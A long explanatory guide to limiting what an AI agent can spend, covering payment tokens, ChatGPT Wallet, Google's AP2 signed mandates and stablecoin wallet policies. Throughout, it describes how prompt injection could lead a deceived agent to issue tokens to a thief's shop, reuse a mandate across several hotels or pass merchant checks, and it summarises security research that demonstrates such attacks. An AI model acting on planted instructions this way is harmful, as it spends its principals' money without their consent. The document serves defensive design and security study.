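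Mercury lets customers restrict requests for card details to particular IP addresses, so someone who steals the agent's login can't fetch the card number from another address. The restriction doesn't prevent purchases by someone who already has the number.

A single-use card limits the damage from a leak because its number cannot get another authorization after the purchase. The firm should create the card only when the agent is ready to pay, so that a thief has less time to use it first. During that time, the hotel card's amount, country and category limits still apply, and the firm's program can reject charges from every hotel except the approved one.

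The safest option is to keep the card number away from the model. A separate program can fill in the payment form after the agent has chosen the room, or the agent can pay with a token made from the card if the seller supports it. For the subscription, if the software seller keeps a card on file, a person can enter the number once and the agent never has to retrieve it.

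## Letting an agent charge a person's existing card

A payer may want an agent to use a card they already have, because this requires no new account and keeps the card's rewards. Giving the agent the card number would expose the whole credit line. Newer systems instead use a payment token, a substitute for the card details that can be limited by amount, merchant and time.

The payer first saves the card with the platform, which is the company whose app runs the agent (OpenAI for ChatGPT, for example). For each purchase, the platform obtains a token, and the seller submits it for payment. A processor or card network then matches the token to the real card and sends the charge to the issuer. The language model never handles the card number, so tricking the model cannot expose it.

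Some tokens are references that only one payment processor can turn back into a card number. Others are substitute card numbers from Visa, Mastercard or American Express that can be entered in an ordinary checkout form. What a thief could do with a stolen token depends largely on which kind it is.

### Tokens that only one seller can charge

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 as a common way for agents and sellers to complete a purchase. Its delegated payment specification covers card payments. Suppose the firm's manager has saved a card in ChatGPT and agrees to book a $380 room. As OpenAI describes the process, it sends the card details to the hotel's payment processor with a set of limits called an allowance. The processor stores both and returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the hotel, which uses it to charge the card through its processor, as it would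 for any other order.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires all six fields of the allowance:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | how the token may be used; only "one_time" is available | one_time |
| `max_amount` | the most the seller can charge, in cents | 38000 |
| `currency` | the currency of the charge | usd |
| `checkout_session_id` | the checkout that the token is for | the hotel's number for this booking |
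| `merchant_id` | the seller that may use the token | the hotel |
| `expires_at` | when the permission ends | an hour after approval |

The processor checks these limits when the seller submits the charge, so a thief who copied the token could not charge it through a different shop. Adyen, a processor that supports the protocol, uses the merchant's Adyen account as the `merchant_id`. Worldpay, another processor, looks up the stored allowance before it takes the payment.

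This arrangement is weak because the processor works for the seller. OpenAI also lets merchants that meet the strictest card-security standard store the card details themselves. Such a merchant would enforce the payer's limits on its own charges. It might also receive the real card number, because OpenAI prefers to send the card network's substitute number but falls back on the real one. A payer who wants an independent check can save a scoped card with the platform instead of an everyday card. The issuer's cap then applies whatever the merchant does. The protocol has a field that marks a card as virtual.

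The only permitted use is "one_time", so the firm's subscription would need a new token every month. Worldpay's version is even more limited because it handles only guest card payments and does not support 3D Secure. It may therefore fail when the issuer requires that identity check.

Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens were the first to follow the specification, but their fields are looser. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists these:

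- `payment_method`, required: the saved card
- `seller_details`, required: a `network_business_profile` that identifies the seller's business and an `external_id`, although each is optional on its own
- `usage_limits`, required: a `max_amount` and a `currency`, with an optional `expires_at`
- `setup_future_usage`, optional: whether the seller intends to save the payment method for later
- `shared_metadata`, optional: labels that the seller can read

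Stripe enforces the limits, and the amount limit applies to what the seller captures. With a token capped at $400, Stripe should refuse a capture of $412. This is an advantage over scoped cards, whose limits do not restrict the final charge. The expiry stops the seller from starting a payment after that time, so a short expiry does not prevent a hotel from capturing an approved payment at check-out.

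A Shared Payment Token can also remain usable after a purchase. According to Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, a token becomes "consumed" when it reaches its amount limit. A $400 token that has paid for a $380 room therefore appears to leave $20 available until it expires or someone revokes it. In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent avoids this by setting the maximum to the exact total. The guide also allows the `external_id` to identify a particular cart. Identifying the cart is worthwhile because a token tied only to a seller might pay for a thief's order at the same shop.

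The token has no monthly limit, so if the firm gave the software seller one token for the year's $1,440, the seller could charge the full amount on the first day. A new $120 token each month is safer, and billing software can work that way. Lago, a billing company that supports Stripe's tokens, reads the token only when a payment is due. The payment fails if the token has expired or been used up, so Lago tells sellers to attach a new one to keep collecting.

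These limits restrict the seller, but they restrict the agent only if something else controls how it gets tokens. In Stripe's guide, the "agent" that chooses the amount and the seller is the application that holds the saved card. If the language model can freely call the function that creates tokens, a planted instruction can make it issue a $4,000 token to a thief's shop, or forty tokens of $100, and each token would still be correctly limited. The firm's program should therefore create the token itself, using a seller and price that the manager has approved, and keep its own running total.

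Few sellers accept these tokens from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced them in September 2025 with Instant Checkout, which let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reports that Instant Checkout was prone to errors and charged merchants 4% of each sale, and that OpenAI retired it in March 2026. TechInformed reports that OpenAI then turned to helping people find products and extended the protocol to sellers' catalogues. ChatGPT apps can still take payments, but Forrester found that most merchants with such apps appear to send buyers to their own sites to pay. Stripe's tokens were still in private preview in June. The protocol is well specified, but the firm cannot assume that a given hotel supports it.

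### Tokens from Visa and Mastercard

With a token from a card network, the platform doesn't need an agreement with each seller. The token also identifies the agent, so the network and the issuer can tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta, a head of product at Stripe, explains that when a customer authorizes an agent to make purchases, Stripe obtains a token from Visa or Mastercard that is "scoped to the customer's intent" and gives it to the agent. The agent can use the same token at many sellers, and the network verifies it for each payment.

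A token that works at several sellers is more convenient than a token for one seller, but a leak could do more harm because a thief might be able to use it at more than one shop. Its safety depends on whether the network confirms that the registered agent is making the payment, and on which limits the "intent" contains. The payer should ask the platform for a list of those limits and who enforces each one.

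Card networks have promised more spending controls than people can use so far. When Visa announced its work with OpenAI in June 2026, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that users "would be able to" set spending caps, restrict merchants and require approval, but that the companies did not yet know exactly what users would see. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, gave the example of asking ChatGPT to find and buy headphones for under $150.

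By mid-November, ChatGPT offered the approval step, but OpenAI still described spending limits, purchase categories and time periods as future features. Mastercard's credentials can include similar limits, but a particular platform may not let the payer set them. The firm should therefore treat the cap as missing until a test purchase above it fails.

Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that after a thousand approvals, an agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" The payer is safer saying no unless a spending cap is already working, because approval may be the only control on that card.

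### ChatGPT Wallet

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, puts these network tokens behind an approval for every purchase. It works inside dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*, describes the steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares a purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card.
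3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.
4. The wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
6. The business charges the token, and the charge appears on the user's real card.

The biometric check is a strong defence against a deceived agent trying to pay alone, because the agent cannot supply the user's fingerprint. It does not protect a user who approves the wrong purchase. The user should also confirm the merchant's name, which is not in Constantin's list of what the user reviews. Afterwards, the user can compare the record with the card statement. Signed mandates are meant to let other parties check such a record too.

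The user checks the amount before the token is created, but it is less clear what the network checks later. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes the token's separate security code and expiry date but does not mention a lock to one merchant or amount. Without such a lock, if someone copied the token's number, the real card number would stay safe and the user would not have to replace the card, but the thief could try the token elsewhere until it expired.

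Besides subscribing to ChatGPT Pro in the US, a user must be at least 18 and have an eligible US-issued card from one of the three networks. The agent that the firm runs on its own software cannot use the wallet. A manager with a Pro subscription could use it to book the Lisbon hotel, which needs a person's approval anyway. It is a bad fit for the data job, which would require 2,000 fingerprint checks a month.

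OpenAI intends to relax the approval step. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as expecting users to delegate purchases "entirely to their agent" over time, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Users would approve those purchases in advance, with biometric checks and records of what they authorized. The limits would then have to replace the user's review, so it would matter a great deal whether the network enforced them or only OpenAI's software did.

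The designs divide the checks like this:

| Token | Amount | Merchant | Expiry | If someone steals the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | the seller's processor, or the seller if it stores cards itself | the same | the same | other sellers cannot charge it |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Token | Stripe, at capture | Stripe | Stripe, if the platform sets one | other sellers cannot charge it |
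| Visa or Mastercard agent token | the network, if the platform offers a cap | the network, if the platform offers a merchant limit | the network | it may work elsewhere, unless the network detects the wrong agent |
| ChatGPT Wallet | the user, before the token exists | the user, if the screen names the merchant | the network | assume that it works elsewhere until it expires |

In every case the issuer still decides whether to approve the charge on the underlying card. It applies the card's own limits, which may be thousands of dollars on an everyday card.

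### How a merchant recognises an agent

A merchant may still block an agent that has a valid token. Online shops have spent years blocking software that buys automatically, and Pogorelec points out that they now have to separate wanted bots from unwanted ones. An agent could claim to be ChatGPT in the text that a browser sends to identify itself, but so could any other program.

Web Bot Auth, the method that OpenAI asks merchants to support, solves this problem by having the agent's software sign each request to the website. The merchant's firewall checks the signature against a public key that the agent's operator has published. If it matches, the merchant knows which operator sent the request.

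Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, lets merchants admit shopping agents that Visa has approved without opening their sites to every bot. An approved agent signs its requests, and the signature indicates whether it is browsing or paying. Each signature is valid only briefly and for one merchant's site, so a thief cannot copy it and use it at another shop.

A valid signature identifies the agent but does not show that it is doing what the payer wants. A genuine ChatGPT agent deceived by planted text would still sign its requests correctly, so the merchant still needs the payment checks and the payer the limits.

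OpenAI warns that fraud systems at the next stage may also flag legitimate purchases and decline or cancel them. It is working on this with the fraud-detection firms Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd, and with the payment companies Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe. Stripe's tokens give sellers a score for how likely it is that a bot is using the credential, and a recommendation to block or continue. A cancellation after the agent has reported success is worse for the payer than an immediate decline, so the firm should check the Lisbon booking with the hotel a day later, while other rooms are still available.

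### Merchants that refuse agents

Some merchants recognise agents and turn them away. United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would keep unauthorized personal agents off its site and app and stop them from booking through travel agencies (*United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents*, 2026). Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that United changed its contract of carriage the same day and can now cancel a reservation that breaks the rule. A traveller who books through an unauthorized agent could therefore lose the seat even after the payment goes through.

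United's public reasons are that customers expose their accounts by sharing passwords, that agents may buy things by mistake or spend air miles, and that some automated actions could break federal rules. For example, passengers must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned items such as explosives. These are good reasons to keep agents out of customer accounts and check-in, but weaker reasons to refuse a booking that the traveller has reviewed and paid for with a token, which need not involve a password. Cross also reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want a new intermediary between the airline and its customers. This commercial motive better explains the wider ban. The word "unauthorized" leaves United free to admit agents on its own terms.

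Steele, citing GeekWire, reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site almost as soon as Muse tried. Amazon has a similar commercial interest in blocking outside agents, because it has its own shopping assistant, Alexa, and an agent that compares shops could take customers elsewhere. A better payment token would not remove that interest.

Other merchants want to admit agents under limits of their own. In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, to launch the following month. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that customers will be able to cap an agent's spending or require approval before it completes a purchase. Merchants are well placed to enforce such limits because they can see every item in the basket. But Walmart's cap can cover only purchases made at Walmart by agents that Walmart recognises,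 so an agent that typed in a card number like an ordinary shopper might avoid it.

Merchants are also cautious because, according to Cross, they usually bear the loss when a customer disputes an agent's purchase. Some banks are cautious too. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let outside agents read account information but block them from moving money, so a bank login is not a reliable substitute for a card or token.

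Before using any of these tokens, the firm should check that the merchant accepts agents, including when the agent books through an intermediary. If the merchant refuses agents, the agent should leave the purchase to a person. It should not disguise itself as a human shopper, because the merchant may cancel the order after taking payment.

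## Signed mandates that record what the agent may buy

The payment tokens described so far limit what a seller can charge, but they usually contain no record of what the payer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds this record as a mandate that the payer signs. The companies that handle the purchase then check it before any money moves.

Version 0.2 of AP2, released in April 2026, has two types of mandate. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either type is "open" if it states constraints and "closed" if it names one exact purchase. These two types replaced the three in the 2025 version: an Intent Mandate for the user's request, a Cart Mandate for what the agent had chosen, and an earlier Payment Mandate for the charge. Many descriptions of AP2 are out of date,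 and tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) still described the old types in July. A developer who followed it would produce mandates that a v0.2 system should reject, because the type has to match exactly.

tianpan.co counts more than 60 partner organizations, but *Beyond the Mandate* found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test. The firm should therefore keep its scoped cards, and treat AP2 as a further check for when a hotel and a card provider support it.

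### The five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The merchant sells the product and checks the Checkout Mandate.
- The credential provider looks after the payer's card or other payment method. It checks the Payment Mandate before releasing a payment token.
- The merchant payment processor takes the payment and checks that the token belongs to this purchase.
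- The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate.

The card network may check the Payment Mandate too, and the issuer approves or declines the charge as usual.

A language model may run any of these except the trusted surface. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. If a model ran the consent screen, planted text could make it show a $360 room while the user signed for something else, and the signature would still be valid. Ordinary code can show the user exactly what they are signing. The checks must also run in ordinary code, even at a merchant whose sales assistant is a language model.

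One company can fill several roles. A hotel could be its own payment processor and credential provider, and would then check the payer's limits on its own charges. The firm should therefore choose a credential provider independent of the seller.

### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the manager is at the screen when the agent finds a $360 room in Lisbon. The purchase goes like this:

1. The hotel signs a checkout, which lists the room, the dates and the price.
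2. The agent prepares a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from it that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. The trusted surface shows the manager the details. The manager approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
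5. The hotel checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, then sends the token to its processor.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment.
7. The hotel returns a signed Checkout Receipt and the processor a signed Payment Receipt. Each records success or an error.

Because of the hash, a thief who copied the Payment Mandate could not use it to pay for a different order.

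In step 3, AP2 allows either the manager or the company that provides the agent to sign. The manager signs with the key tied to a digital credential, which must come from an issuer that the merchant and credential provider trust. The company signs with its own key after the manager approves. This second option is easier to set up, but everyone must then trust the company to have asked the manager and to keep its key away from the agent.

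AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout can often replace this process, since the user approves the exact purchase anyway. The firm wants a person to approve every hotel booking, so it loses little by using an ordinary checkout at a hotel that doesn't support AP2.

### A purchase without the user

Mandates are more useful when nobody is there to approve the final cart. For example, if the three approved hotels are full, the manager may want the agent to book as soon as a room becomes free.

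The agent first states its interpretation of the purchase request. It then drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate, which state constraints instead of an exact purchase. The manager reads them on the trusted surface, approves them and leaves. Both mandates contain the public half of the agent's own key pair (the agent key), so a thief who copied them could not use them without the private half.

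When a room appears, the hotel signs a checkout as before. The agent fills in closed mandates for that room and signs them with the agent key. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, and the open and closed Checkout Mandates to the hotel. Each recipient has its own checks:

| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Hotel | that the hotel and the room satisfy the open Checkout Mandate |
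| Credential provider, and the network if it takes part | that the amount, payee, card and other payment terms satisfy the open Payment Mandate |
| Payment processor | that the payment token belongs to this checkout |

A verifier that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. This is safer than the spending controls on many cards and wallets, where an empty or unknown field means no limit. The verifier can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, and the agent can then ask the manager to approve the exact purchase. The firm should have its agent do this instead of looking for a hotel with looser checks.

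### Writing the limits for the hotel

The Payment Mandate has eight constraints:

| Constraint | What it limits | Hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| `payment.amount_range` | the amount of each payment, in one currency | at most $370 |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | who can receive the money | the three approved hotels |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | which card or account pays | the single-use hotel card |
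| `payment.reference` | which open Checkout Mandate the payment belongs to | the one for this room |
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | how often and how many times the agent may reuse the mandate | leave out |
| `payment.budget` | the total across all uses | leave out |
| `payment.execution_date` | when the payment may take place | leave out |
| `payment.allowed_pisps` | which companies may start a bank transfer | leave out |

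In AP2's format, the open Payment Mandate would look roughly like this, with placeholders for the identifiers, the hash and the key:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 37000},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": [
      {"id": "hotel-1", "name": "First approved hotel"},
      {"id": "hotel-2", "name": "Second approved hotel"},
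      {"id": "hotel-3", "name": "Third approved hotel"}]},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments", "allowed": [
      {"id": "hotel-card", "type": "card"}]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "HASH-OF-OPEN-CHECKOUT-MANDATE"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}},
  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

The `cnf` field holds the agent's public key. The `exp` value is 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027, which gives the agent until the end of December to find a room. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task, and its sample mandates last one hour.

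AP2 does not change how card networks and issuers process a payment, so the ceiling is $370, as on the scoped card, to leave room for late charges. The mandate will also fail for any hotel that prices its rooms in another currency, so if the hotels use euros, the firm should write the ceiling in euros.

None of the eight constraints limits which nights the agent can book. `payment.execution_date` limits the day of the payment, which could be months before the trip. The nights should be specified in the open Checkout Mandate, where `checkout.line_items` lists acceptable products by identifier. This works if the hotel has a separate identifier for that room on those nights. If the hotel uses one identifier for a double room on any date, the agent could book the wrong week without breaking any limit. In that case, the manager should approve the exact booking instead.

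Mandates suit the other two jobs less well. For the subscription, the firm can combine a monthly recurrence, a limit of 12 uses and a ceiling of $120. The data job needs a budget of $20 a month, but `payment.budget` is a total for the life of the mandate, so someone would have to sign a new mandate each month. Each one-cent request would also need its own signed checkout, two closed mandates and two receipts.

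### Who counts the purchases

The hotel mandate has no recurrence constraint because the firm wants one room, but nothing in the mandate prevents a second use. A deceived agent could sign closed mandates for all three hotels, each within the $370 ceiling, and spend up to $1,110. It could also book the same hotel repeatedly.

AP2 addresses this by forbidding the agent to present another open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the previous one was rejected. The rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assigns this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which is the language model. This appears to be a mistake, because AP2's implementation advice suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before signing it. That design would work if the code kept the agent key and the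 receipts where the model could not access them, but AP2 presents it as only one option.

The credential provider is the verifier best placed to count the bookings because it issues every payment token for the card. Each hotel sees one valid booking, not the other two. A payment processor sees only its own merchants' payments, and the network sees the mandates only if someone shares them.

AP2 does not clearly require the credential provider to count purchases. If a mandate has a budget or a recurrence limit, the provider has to check it, which requires a record of earlier purchases. For a single purchase like the hotel, AP2 specifies only that credential providers, networks and processors "MAY reject" overlapping mandates. A provider could therefore follow the specification and still release three tokens.

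The firm should ask its credential provider whether it rejects a second use of a single-purchase mandate, and test that it does. The mandate should allow only one payment method, because two credential providers would each see only the payments made through them. The single-use card adds protection because its issuer enforces the one-purchase limit without needing to know about the mandate. This limits the firm's exposure to $370 plus any late charges. If the firm doesn't use that card and no one tracks how often the mandate is used, the only limit is what the underlying card allows before the mandate expires.

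This weakness predates v0.2. As *Beyond the Mandate* recounts, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) found that v0.1 mandates could be open to undetected reuse. It proposes tying each mandate to its context with a single-use number, which adds about 3.8 milliseconds. That delay is trivial for a hotel booking, and if the verifier records used numbers, the check doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy.

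### What a mandate proves

If the signatures and hashes are valid, a set of mandates and receipts shows which terms someone signed, which key they used, and which checkout the payment was for. It can therefore serve as evidence in a dispute, but it does not show that the agent understood the user.

The manager's request for a room "for 9 and 10 March" could mean two nights, with check-out on the 11th, or one night, with check-out on the 10th. If the agent assumes one night and the manager approves the screen without noticing, every signature will be genuine and every constraint will hold, but the traveller will have no room for the second night. AP2 presents mandates as proof of intent that addresses errors and hallucinations by agents. Mandates help by giving the user a precise statement to check, but the agent drafts that statement and only the user can tell whether it is right.

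According to AP2, the constraints also strictly limit the damage when an agent chooses badly. This is true only if the constraints match the user's request. In the camera purchase from *Beyond the Mandate*, they were looser than what the user had asked for. Here too, the trusted surface can help by showing the user's original words next to the limits and clearly showing any missing limit.

A mandate also has no effect on purchases outside AP2. An agent that can read the card number can pay on an ordinary checkout page, where no credential provider checks for a mandate.

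### What security researchers found

Early tests focused on the agent. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) used prompt injection to attack a shopping agent built on AP2 v0.1. *Beyond the Mandate*, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the software company Intuit, is the broadest analysis of v0.2. It divides a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to keeping records, and considers five ways to build an AP2 system, such as with a single agent on each side or with a marketplace that acts on behalf of many sellers.

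The researchers listed 48 threats and scored each out of 10. They averaged a conventional severity rating with a rating for agent features, such as autonomy and tool use, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because they had demonstrations but knew of no attacks on real deployments. For example, manipulation of what an agent reads before signing received ratings of 8.3 and 6.5, for a score of 7.2. Eight threats scored 7.0 or more, the threshold for high risk, in at least one of the five designs.

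The team then built its own test system and demonstrated all eight in five scenarios. None of them involved a forged signature.

| Property that failed | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| The signed limits match the user's request | Ordinary code enforces the user's limits; nothing the merchant writes can raise a ceiling or remove a restriction; the consent screen shows the exact maximum and any missing payee limit |
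| The credential provider knows who is calling it, and the agent knows which server answered | Tie each tool to one server; sign every call with the caller's identity, role and transaction |
| Each merchant's payment tokens stay separate from other merchants' tokens | Label each stored token with its merchant and check the label before releasing it |
| Both sides use the protections of v0.2 | Match the protocol identifier exactly and refuse to fall back to v0.1 |
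| Fraud signals come from a trustworthy source | Accept them only inside the signed mandate or with a signature from an approved source |

These demonstrations show what can go wrong, but not how often it will. Several depend on mistakes in a particular system that a careful company would avoid, such as storing tokens without merchant labels. The handling of fraud signals is a more serious problem for AP2 itself. According to its documentation, the trusted surface collects these signals, but *Beyond the Mandate* reports that Google's reference code lets the agent fill them in and that no verifier checks where they came from. Developers often copy reference code, so this problem deserves an early fix. The analysis reports no reply from AP2's maintainers.

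The scoring method gives consistent results, but it can rank threats oddly from a payer's point of view. Eight outside experts applied it to a sample of the threats and agreed with the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. Reuse of a mandate has a conventional severity of 8.9, higher than the 8.3 for manipulated reading matter. However, its score for a single agent drops to 6.3, below the high-risk group, because it depends less on the features of agents. The lower score does not reduce the payer's loss, which is $1,110 in the case of three bookings.

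The researchers also wrote a scanner that looks for these threats in an AP2 system. It found all six threats they tested where the agent and the merchant shared a tool server, but only three of five where several agents worked together. One of the two it missed was manipulation of what an agent reads before signing, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the signed limits will match the user's request.

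According to *Signed but Unbound* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues verified AP2, x402, the Machine Payments Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). They used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. A researcher describes the messages, what an attacker can do, and a property such as "nobody can use this mandate for another checkout". Tamarin then searches for a proof that the property holds in every possible run, or for a run that breaks it. This can reveal flaws that testing would miss, because no tester can try every order of messages.

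Such a proof covers only what the model includes. *Beyond the Mandate* points out that analyzing the signed messages will miss failures in how the agent decided what to sign. You et al. add that earlier analyses identify the payee as a merchant or take the recipient from the merchant's request. They note that a stablecoin wallet instead signs a transfer to an address, and that this signed transfer can permit more than the mandate does.

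### Other mandate formats

Mastercard has its own format, Verifiable Intent. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes it as after-the-fact proof of what the user authorized, meant for resolving disputes rather than preventing bad payments. So a payer whose platform offers it should still ask who can refuse a charge above the limit. The paper also proposes an addition to AP2 that ties the credential provider's token to the cart, the merchant and a single-use number.

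AP2 does not yet cover an agent that hands part of its task to another agent, such as a travel agent that passes the hotel search to a booking specialist. *Mandato* (2026), a research design for mandates on agents' actions in general, covers this case. In it, a mandate that one agent passes to another can only narrow the original permission, and an action that needed a person's confirmation still needs it further down the chain. The verifier checks every signature and every narrowing step. Until AP2 has an equivalent, the firm should give a second agent its own mandate and card instead of letting the first agent share its own.

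## Setting spending limits on a stablecoin wallet

The data job needs a wallet that can make 2,000 one-cent payments a month but cannot spend more than $20. This limit can come from the wallet's balance, a service that holds the key, the contract code of a smart account, or a combination of these.

### A small balance

The simplest way to limit spending is to keep little money in the wallet, because the token contract rejects any transfer larger than the balance. Only someone with access to the funding account can raise this limit, so the login for that account should stay off the agent's machine.

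A wallet's balance limits only the total an agent can spend, so a deceived agent with $20 could send it all to a stranger in one payment. Unspent money also accumulates. If the agent spends $12 of the $20 in January and the firm then adds another $20, the wallet holds $28. The firm should instead add only $12, to bring the balance back to $20.

Someone who takes over the agent's machine and copies the key can take the balance and then wait for the next refill. The firm would then need a new wallet. If a provider holds the key, a breach there puts the same $20 at risk, and the firm can't use the money during an outage.

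In March 2025 an attacker got into the control dashboard of AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency on X, and made the agent send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. A low limit that the dashboard could not change, such as a small balance or a cap at a signing service, would have reduced the loss. Better instructions to the model would not have helped, because the attacker was using the operators' own controls.

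### A service that checks before it signs

A signing service holds the wallet's key and signs only payments that satisfy the owner's policy. Stablecoin Insider explains that the service does not sign a payment for an x402 request over the cap, so the seller receives no money. It recommends logging these refusals, since they may reveal attempts at prompt injection.

Coinbase has several products of this kind with different rules. In one, only the owner can set the maximum spending per call and per session, and the agent can pay x402 services but cannot send money to arbitrary addresses. This prevents a direct transfer to a thief, though a thief could still set up an x402 service and charge for it. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, which an agent operates with typed commands, also caps spending per session and per transaction, but it lets the agent send money and trade tokens. The data job needs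 neither ability, so the first product suits it better.

A session cap does not limit total spending for the month. If the agent can start 30 sessions in a month, a $1 cap allows $30. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) describes session limits with the same problem, which Amazon's cloud platform enforces on top of a wallet from Coinbase or from Privy, a wallet company that Stripe owns. A firm that uses either wallet should also keep the balance small.

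Developers who want more detailed rules can write them in Coinbase's *Policy Engine*. The engine checks the rules in order, applies the first one that matches, and refuses the request if none does. That default is safe, but putting two conditions in separate rules can undo it. If one rule accepts any payment of $1 or less and another accepts any payment to the data seller, the engine will allow a $1 payment to a thief and a $500 payment to the seller. To allow only payments of $1 or less to the seller, the firm has to put both conditions in the same rule.

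Coinbase's *EVM Policies* supplies sample rules for Ethereum, Base and similar blockchains. Two of them do little to protect a USDC wallet:

- One caps the amount of ether in a transaction. A USDC transfer moves no ether, so it passes whatever its size.
- The other lists the addresses that a transaction may go to. A USDC transfer goes to the USDC contract, and the payee's address is inside the message. Once the list includes that contract, as one of the samples does, the agent can pay anyone.

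Another sample policy caps the change in the wallet's dollar value, which does cover USDC. But it applies only to transactions, and an x402 payment in USDC usually starts as a signed message. Coinbase's sample for these messages restricts which contract they are meant for, but not the amount or the payee. None of the samples adds up payments over a month. A program can change these rules only if its API key has permission to modify policies, and the agent's key should not have that permission.

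Circle's agent wallets are closer to what the firm needs. The owner caps spending per transaction, day, week and month, and can list the addresses that may receive money. When the agent submits an approval, which gives another party an allowance to draw tokens, Circle counts the full allowance against these caps. But Circle checks only requests that go through its own service, so another party can still draw on an allowance that the wallet granted before the firm set its limits. The firm can avoid this by using a new wallet.

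Circle emails a code to the sign-in address to confirm a new limit. An agent that can read that inbox can approve its own increase, and Circle warns against giving an agent unrestricted access to the account. The example firm could easily make this mistake, because an agent that books hotels may need to read confirmation emails. The wallet should have a separate mailbox.

To change an existing limit, the owner must first reset the old rule, and the default of 100 USDC a month applies until a new one is in place. Resetting an address list also temporarily removes its protection. The firm should stop the agent during the change and check whether a reset requires an emailed code, since Circle's guide mentions the code only for setting a rule.

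### When the machine or the provider fails

If someone takes over the agent's machine, a signing service limits the damage because the key is stored elsewhere, but the thief can still use the agent's session. Circle's sessions last 28 days and store their secrets in the operating system's keychain. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a session file with restricted permissions on the agent's machine. These permissions keep out other users of the computer, but not a malicious program running under the agent's account. In both cases, the policy has to limit what the thief can spend.

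A breach at the provider is more serious, because the provider enforces the policy. Circle splits each key between two servers, which must cooperate to produce a signature, and says it cannot move funds without the user's involvement. Circle runs both servers for its agent wallets, which are a form of what it calls user-controlled wallets. An attacker who breached both servers and got past the sign-in check could presumably sign payments above every cap. With another type of Circle wallet, the customer can run one of the servers and must authorize each signature. This adds a second check but is too much work for a $20 budget. The agent cannot pay during an outage at Circle.

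Some providers make limits harder to change. Cobo, for example, attaches them to an agreement called a pact and fixes them once the pact is active. A deceived agent cannot raise the cap of an active pact, but it could still seek a higher cap through a new one, so a person should have to approve each new pact.

### Rules in contract code

The firm owns the smart account and can use its key to change the rules in the account's contract code. The agent must not have that key, so it gets a separate account or key with limited rights.

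Coinbase's spend permissions are the simplest version. The process has four steps:

1. The firm signs a permission that names the agent's account as the spender.
2. The agent's account asks a contract called the permission manager for some of the money.
3. The manager checks that the permission is valid and that the amount fits within what remains for the period.
4. The manager has the firm's account transfer the tokens to the agent's account, which can then pay the seller.

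According to Coinbase's description of the contract, the tokens go to the spender, not the final payee, so a spend permission cannot restrict the agent to one data seller. It works like an automatic refill with a limit. The agent should draw small amounts, because the permission does not limit what the agent does with money already in its own account.

A spending limit enforced by contract code holds even when an agent makes many payments at once. A blockchain processes transactions in order, so the manager deducts each withdrawal from the allowance before it checks the next. Forty simultaneous requests for $1 can therefore draw at most $20 from a $20 allowance, whereas a service that is slow to update its running total might approve all forty.

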